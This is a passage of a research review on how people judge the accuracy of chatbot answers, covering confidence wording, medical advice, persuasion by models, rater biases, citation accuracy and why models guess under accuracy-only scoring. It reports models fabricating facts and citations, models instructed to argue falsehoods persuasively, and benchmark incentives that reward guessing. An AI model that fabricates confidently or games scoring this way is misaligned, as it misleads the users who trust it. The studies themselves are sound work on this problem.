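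|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2: ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini: ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini: AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o mini was slightly underconfident on the trivia questions, while its users were overconfident. The two calibration errors look similar because ECE ignores the direction of the error.

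The choice of questions probably exaggerated the users' overconfidence. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A user who expected it to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. But the difficulty of the questions can't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones within the set.

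### Longer explanations and matched wording

The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Each explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". It then continued at length, continued briefly, or stopped after naming the answer. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

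People's confidence rose with each step in the certainty expressed, so they understood the phrases. It also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help them find the errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giskard's tests suggested that long answers may sometimes be better, but readers in this experiment trusted them more regardless of whether they were.

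In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of linking them, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" wording when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap in AUC between users and the model.

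The estimate is somewhat optimistic because no participant actually used a chatbot that worked this way, and because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Still, averaged over every cut-off they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65, better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave similar gains.

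Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they kept the model's choice 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't improve their choices. They could recognize a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to replace it, so wording that signals doubt would mainly help someone who can look the answer up.

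### Confidence labels that don't track the truth

Wording can help only if it follows the model's accuracy. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested what happens when it doesn't. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 American adults one mock screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. Most also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, a set of source icons, or both, which the researchers attached to right and wrong answers alike.

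People rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average, and that of wrong answers at 3.63, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the ratings roughly follow a normal curve, a person who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than a person who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time. That is close to the AUC of about 0.6 in the older experiment, though the two designs differ.

Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as the answer's accuracy did. Its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a low-confidence label made people somewhat more doubtful of both.

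Interviews with eight AI users suggest that people can also misunderstand confidence scores. Some took "85% confidence" to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the model had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. A label intended to show users what to check could therefore lead that user to skip checking.

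Hedging doesn't always reduce trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment by Xu and others in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. A model that sometimes hedges may seem more honest, but that impression is justified only if it hedges on the claims it is more likely to get wrong.

### Medical advice

Medical questions are a hard test, because most people can't check the answer and a wrong one can hurt them. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used answers from GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, to questions that patients had asked doctors online. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. In the main comparison, 96 people rated the trustworthiness of GPT-3's and doctors' answers from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written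 them. The averages were 4.26 for GPT-3's more accurate answers, 4.06 for its less accurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors'.

The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, but people didn't rate the low-accuracy answers below the doctors'. "Low accuracy" was a broad category, though. An answer could fall into it even if one physician judged it accurate and the other three judged it "maybe" accurate. Some of the answers people trusted may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

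People judged accuracy much better in a more recent study. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 pieces of chatbot advice on problems such as chest pain and heartburn. On average, about 75% agreed that a piece of accurate advice was accurate, while 23% said the same of a piece of inaccurate advice. Trust in inaccurate advice was two points lower on a seven-point scale.

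The errors were easier to spot than a wrong dose of labetalol. One piece of advice was to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and only 11% believed it. Another attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% believed it. Participants also saw three pieces of advice about each problem, so they could compare a bad answer with a better one, whereas each person in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a single answer. People in that experiment rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, but this caution didn't help them tell the right dose from the wrong one.

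Denecke and Gabarron found that the chatbot's tone made little difference. However, people rated each of the five inaccurate answers as less confident (3.9 to 4.3 out of 7) than any of the ten accurate ones (4.8 to 5.8), including those written to sound sure. Perhaps advice that people disbelieve also sounds less confident to them. This study can't show whether that is so, because the researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate, everyone saw the answers in the same order, and the design did not vary tone and accuracy independently.

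How a chatbot presents itself can affect trust even among people with some training. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a test with community health workers known as ASHAs. On straightforward cases, they trusted 90% of the wrong advice from "ASHA-Friend-Bot" but only 9.1% of the wrong advice from "Health-Dept-Bot". They also accepted more of the second bot's correct advice (90.5%, compared with about 75% for the first), so general distrust of that bot doesn't explain the difference. These percentages may rest on very few answers, since 9.1% is what one case in 11 would give.

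Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct classifications fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wasn't a chatbot, but the radiologists could examine the evidence themselves, which few chatbot users can do.

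### Repeated use with and without feedback

Regular users have seen many of a chatbot's answers, so they might learn how much to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again.

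The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to use falsehoods. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and was right about half the time. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The table shows how many students the model persuaded in the fifth conversation.

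| Model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the students trusted a model that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. With feedback they became more careful, but most still followed the model that had always been wrong.

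These students were easy to persuade because they had been very unsure about the fifth question. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. On that question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with it and received feedback, it persuaded 21% if it had always been wrong before and 67% if it had always been right. Without feedback, it persuaded 48% and 38% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

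Feedback therefore protected students from the unreliable model but made them more vulnerable to the reliable one's mistakes. Students could reasonably trust an adviser that had been right four times out of four, but from that record they could judge only its general reliability, not whether its current answer was right.

Knowledge of the subject helped more directly. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a false claim as of a true one. At 90% confidence, true claims persuaded people about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. Higher confidence made people harder to persuade when their own answer was right, but made less difference when it was wrong.

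The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. When the adviser disagreed with a participant in their first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and the humans persuaded 50%. People's trust in the model started high and fell when feedback showed that it was wrong.

These experiments measure how people respond to a model that is trying to persuade them, and ordinary fabrications may be less forceful. Argument made a large difference in the third experiment, where conversations succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line message that only named an answer. But chatbots often add a plausible explanation to something they make up, even without being told to persuade, so the conversations are probably closer to everyday use than the one-line message.

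### What users say about their own trust

People sound more discerning when they describe their own use of chatbots. In a survey of 192 people by Ryser and colleagues in the winter of 2024–25, 49% of the chatbot users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. The researchers conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation rather than reject chatbots altogether.

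Some of the answers support this. One participant trusted the information completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on an important subject they knew nothing about. About 11% described adjusting their trust in this way. Since the questions were open-ended and optional, others may do the same but not have mentioned it.

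Adjusting trust to the stakes is sensible even for people who can't recognize a fabrication, because it helps them decide when to check, though not which answers are wrong. Some participants seem to have lost trust only when they saw an example of a hallucination in the survey. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. A person like that may become more cautious about every answer, including the correct ones.

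The survey couldn't compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of the answers they had received. Some experiments can, and they give reasons for caution about self-reports. Among the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment who got no feedback, those whose adviser had always been right gave lower ratings of how often it was wrong than the others did (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale). But they were no more likely to follow its advice in the final conversation.

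People may also overrate their ability to judge a chatbot's accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could do this, and about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. Both findings can be true if people check occasionally, but neither study observed whether people actually checked.

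The evidence on expertise is also mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers about it. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, reports that participants' confidence in their own judgment and knowledge of how chatbots work helped them reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Trust in the chatbot and self-rated familiarity with the subject both hurt in those cases, though trust helped when the chatbot was right.

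### What helps people find the errors

An intervention helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it affects their trust in the two differently. Matched wording did this in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation because it gave readers some of the model's own information. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer is a similar idea, but results so far are less encouraging. In a study cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting led people to reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones. Such a change can be useful where errors cause serious harm, but it is at least partly a general loss of trust.

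Disclaimers are even weaker. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the share of people who would seek a second opinion varied widely between scenarios and reached nearly 90% both with and without a disclaimer. A standard disclaimer, like a general warning to jurors, applies equally to right and wrong statements.

Explanations often have the opposite effect from disclaimers. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), earlier research found that explanations make people rely more on AI advice without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), 80 online workers checked factual claims using ChatGPT's explanations or search results. People worked faster with the explanations and were similarly accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against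 the claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than with search results. Showing them the explanation and the search results together did not help either.

Readers who check a chatbot's sources get evidence from outside the model. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which checking the sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong answers. The presence of sources alone seemed to make answers more credible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) likewise notes that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

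Many people never open the links, so the design of the page matters. Warren and colleagues point to research in which people engaged more with the evidence when they could expand it within the answer. Several of their interviewees wanted the relevant passage quoted next to the claim, which would let them compare the two without leaving the chat. One had followed a chatbot's links and found that the websites didn't exist.

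## What raters and search users reward besides accuracy

People rate or vote on an answer as a whole, so an answer containing a false statement can still do well if the rater misses the error, or notices it but likes the answer for other reasons. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much errors lower people's ratings and how many errors people notice when asked to look for them.

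### Which errors lower a rating

The researchers had four language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Including the human-written texts that came with each task, they collected 900 texts. One group of paid online workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

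A statistical model then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most. False statements lowered it much less, and so did misrepresenting the user's own material, for example in a summary. The raters may have overlooked errors that the other group found by looking for them, or they may have noticed the errors and not minded much. Either way, a language model would lose more points for declining to answer than for making something up.

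The researchers also tested whether people can judge accuracy separately from other qualities. They showed some workers an answer to a different request. Such an answer is off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked more of these answers as factually wrong. This is probably a halo effect like the one in HUMAINE's votes, so even a question about accuracy may partly measure how much people liked the answer.

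Other research suggests that people give errors little weight. According to Petrova and colleagues, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) found that people are less sensitive to errors and favour answers that agree with their own stance, while advanced language models put more emphasis on correctness. Hosking and colleagues cite an experiment by Kabir and others on programming questions, in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, but people still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time.

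### Errors in assertive answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of 1,500 answers by giving the model instructions that the workers couldn't see. They told it to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or to use very simple or very technical language. Since changing the style might also change the number of real errors, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

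| Style | Marked by workers | Found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in the cautious answers. The cautious answers were usually shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in the assertive answers, compared with more than half in the cautious ones.

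The researchers' figures are rough. They checked about 60 answers in each style, so the 24.6% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and they were hoping for a particular result. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 2.2% versus 24.6%.

The workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers, which gave them little reason to spend long checking. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on each pair, while looking for several kinds of error in each answer.

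Assertive answers also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, although good answers may just sound more assertive. The cautious style got the lowest ratings, but it also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may partly explain its low ratings.

### Perceived usefulness and citation accuracy

Links to sources should make it easier to catch fabrications. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested how often the links support the text. In early 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

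In one answer, an engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The NASA page it cited said only that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time. The link was real and on the right subject, but it didn't support the claim.

The researchers used two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

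citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that fully support their sentence. *P* is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. The first sentence has one citation, which fully supports it. The second has two, and each supports half of it. The third has two irrelevant citations, and the fourth has none. Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%.

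Raters first scored how helpful and informative each answer was, from 1 to 5, and only then opened the sources.

| Engine | Perceived usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The correlation between usefulness and precision was −0.96, but that figure comes from only four averages. The correlation between usefulness and recall was about −0.5, and it turns positive without YouChat. The raters scored usefulness before they opened the sources, so they can't have been marking engines down for accurate citations.

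Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation. Engines that copied or closely paraphrased web pages tended to have precise citations, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution.

YouChat had the highest usefulness score even though its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. The unsupported sentences weren't necessarily false, since the study measured support and not truth. But raters couldn't tell from their first impressions which engine's answers they could verify.

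### Votes for irrelevant citations

Search Arena, a section of the Chatbot Arena website, lets volunteers compare two unnamed models that can search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes from its first seven weeks. They added features of the answers, such as the number of citations, to the usual ranking formula. With one added feature, the chance that model A beats model B is

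1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *βd*)</sup>),

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale, *d* is the difference in the feature, converted to a standard scale, and *β* is how strongly the feature goes with winning.

The number of citations had a *β* of 0.209, which means that if two models are equally strong and one is a unit higher on the citation scale, that model has a 55% chance of winning. Answer length had a stronger association, with a *β* of 0.334.

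For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had an AI system compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. The *β* was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either kind would raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even matchup from 50% to about 57%, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

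A voter would have had to read the cited pages closely to notice that many of the citations were irrelevant. Some led to pages on a related subject, and others to pages that said something slightly different from the answer.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding irrelevant links to an answer would win votes. A model that reads more pages may give a better answer and also pick up more irrelevant citations. The number of citations wasn't decisive, since reasoning models cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning but generally performed better.

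One comparison suggests that voters value more than the links themselves. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary Chatbot Arena, hiding the citations. They did about equally well overall, with 143 wins for the version with search, 156 for the version without and 245 ties, but voters significantly preferred the version with search on factual questions. The researchers think this was because its answers contained more precise dates, names and statistics. Voters may have recognised a better-informed answer, but precise details look just as convincing when a model has made them up.

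### How well newer systems' citations hold up

Search-based systems have improved a lot since 2023, but their citations can still look better than they are. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

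| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link will usually find a real page on the right subject, but has to read it closely to tell whether it supports the claim.

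In this test, citations became less reliable as the models did more research. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even so, the links still worked and the pages were still on topic, and a user might well trust a report more because it draws on more searches.

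The method may exaggerate the problem. An AI judge decided whether each page supported the claim and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on the DRBench benchmark, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which up to 90% of medical answers lacked full support from their sources. The rate depends on the task and the scoring, so no single percentage describes current systems.

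Even a citation that supports the claim can mislead. In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's BBC stories. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best systems answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly. In about a third of all errors, the chatbot had found a related source with different facts and answered from it, giving little or no warning.

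For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. A user who checked that site would have found support for the answer, but wouldn't have known about the discrepancy without also seeing the BBC article.

The cited page may also be unreliable. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which about 16% of the sources cited by four search engines were AI-generated.

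### Cheap signs and costly checks

Readers can see a firm tone, a precise number or a row of links at once, but they need time or knowledge to find out whether it is justified. Models can also attach these features to false statements as easily as to true ones. Refusals are easier to recognize than factual errors. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, agreement between workers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

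Checking an answer takes much longer than voting on it. The raters trained by Liu and colleagues needed about four minutes to judge one answer with citations. At that rate, a Search Arena volunteer would need about eight minutes to compare two answers properly, and the only benefit to them would be a better-informed vote.

Signs of reliability can also discourage checking. Suppose checking a claim takes one minute and acting on a false one wastes 20. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is false is above 5%. A reader who thinks 10% of unsourced claims are false should check them. If a link lowers the reader's estimate to 3%, the reader will sensibly skip the check, even if the link doesn't support the claim. This may be why participants in the weight-guessing experiment bought feedback less often when their adviser was confident.

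On this account, voters reward models for looking reliable even if each voter cares about the truth and makes a reasonable decision about how to spend a few minutes.

### Raters who check

People do penalise errors more when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters compared pairs of answers and could see the source material. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%), they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 82%, which is still better than chance.

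The raters who found so many unsupported sentences for Liu and colleagues weren't experts either. They were 34 online workers who had passed a qualifying test and received personal feedback on their mistakes. On a sample that three people judged independently, any two raters agreed more than 82% of the time. The same raters had just given the answers an average of 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness, and they found the problems once their task required them to open the sources. The researchers didn't ask them to score usefulness again, so we don't know how much an unsupported claim would have lowered the score.

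Asking people to look for errors may help a little. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall ratings from the workers who had marked errors, and these ratings followed the errors more closely than other people's ratings did, partly because the same person marked the errors and gave the rating. Asking people to look for errors also doesn't help with the ones they miss.

Expert raters can differ sharply from ordinary ones. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how experts and online workers scored summaries, using a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance and −0.35 on consistency. The measure also falls when one group gives generally lower scores, so the negative figure doesn't necessarily mean that the workers preferred inconsistent summaries.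 The workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests that they were giving a general impression rather than judging each quality separately.

Collecting more votes solves only part of this problem. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, ordinary raters agreed poorly with one another (0.08 to 0.27 on three qualities). Their average ratings agreed better with the experts' (0.41 to 0.53), because averaging cancels out individual quirks. But averaging can't remove a bias that most raters share. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), online workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Neither study was about factual errors, but averaging would also fail to correct for a fabrication that nearly every rater overlooks.

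Ordinary users' votes still contain useful information. When three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since only the user knows why they asked the question.

Experts don't always check either. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how ten experts judged a system that answers questions about research papers. Most of them preferred a system that admits its limits to one that attempts an unreliable answer. The ratings collected by Hosking and colleagues would favor the opposite. Yet only one of the ten experts deliberately checked whether the citations were correct, and the others found wrong citations only by chance.

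## Why models guess, and whether training on approval makes errors more convincing

Models can learn to guess without any human rater, because automatic tests give no credit for "I don't know". Human raters also mark refusals down more than false statements. Training on human approval may separately make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that scoring leads models to guess.

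### How error-free text can produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The revised version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on four leading models.

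The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict each next word in a huge collection of text. Errors in the text can lead to false statements in the output, but Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce false statements even if the text contained no errors and included plenty of examples of people saying "I don't know".

Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* plausible falsehoods, the model's answer counts as "true" when the probability is above 1/*E* and as "false" otherwise. The share of false statements that the model writes is then at least

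2 × (share of test items it gets wrong) − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of true statements. The last term, *δ*, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cutoff with the share of the real text that they make up. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could predict the text better just by raising or lowering all those probabilities together.

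Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, one is true and 364 are false. The model has no information to separate them, so it gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. It therefore answers "false" every time and gets the true items wrong, which make up half the test. No date is above the cutoff, so *δ* is 0, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

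Some birthdays appear in the training text only once, for example in an obituary. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of observations that were of things seen only once. If 200 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen just once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many similar facts are probably missing from it.

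The exact minimum, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates and no miscalibration, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million. The simple rule therefore needs a large training set. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship.

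One-off facts can't explain every fabrication. Books and research papers usually appear in many places, such as their authors' websites and other papers' references, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models also make errors on tasks they are badly suited to. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process text in chunks called tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

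The proof also covers only models that have just finished pretraining. For example, a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate anything. After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements, in stages called post-training. Why models still guess after post-training needs a different explanation.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

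Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 40% sure of an answer can expect 0.4 points from guessing and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer costs three points, the expected score from guessing is

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4,

so the model should abstain. With a penalty of *L* points, a guess is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). That is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Without a penalty, even a 1% chance is worth taking.

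The Omniscience Index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so the same guess, with a 40% chance of being right, would lower a model's score by 0.2 points on average. But Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may earn less than a fair answer containing fabrications. Human exams often have the same flaw, although some, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers.

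This scoring can hide large differences in error rates, as it does with two of OpenAI's models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy. When the instructions stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

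Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adding a safeguard against fabrication. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers when the questions included no information about scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

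| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers but lowered the model's accuracy by ten points. A developer that wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. With a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raises Gemini's score from 43 to 52 and also raises the other three models' scores.

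The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The result with no penalty is less informative, because in that case the safeguard picked the better of two answers and never abstained.

### Objections to the guessing account

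The experiment shows that accuracy rankings reward guessing. Measuring how much developers respond to that reward would require changing the rankings and watching what happens to later models. The sharp fall in hallucination rates during 2026 confirms that developers can train models to abstain, but not that a change in scoring led them to do it.

Incentives also can't be the whole explanation, because the models guessed too much even when they had the scoring rule. When the instructions reflected a penalty of three or nine points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to act on the estimate.

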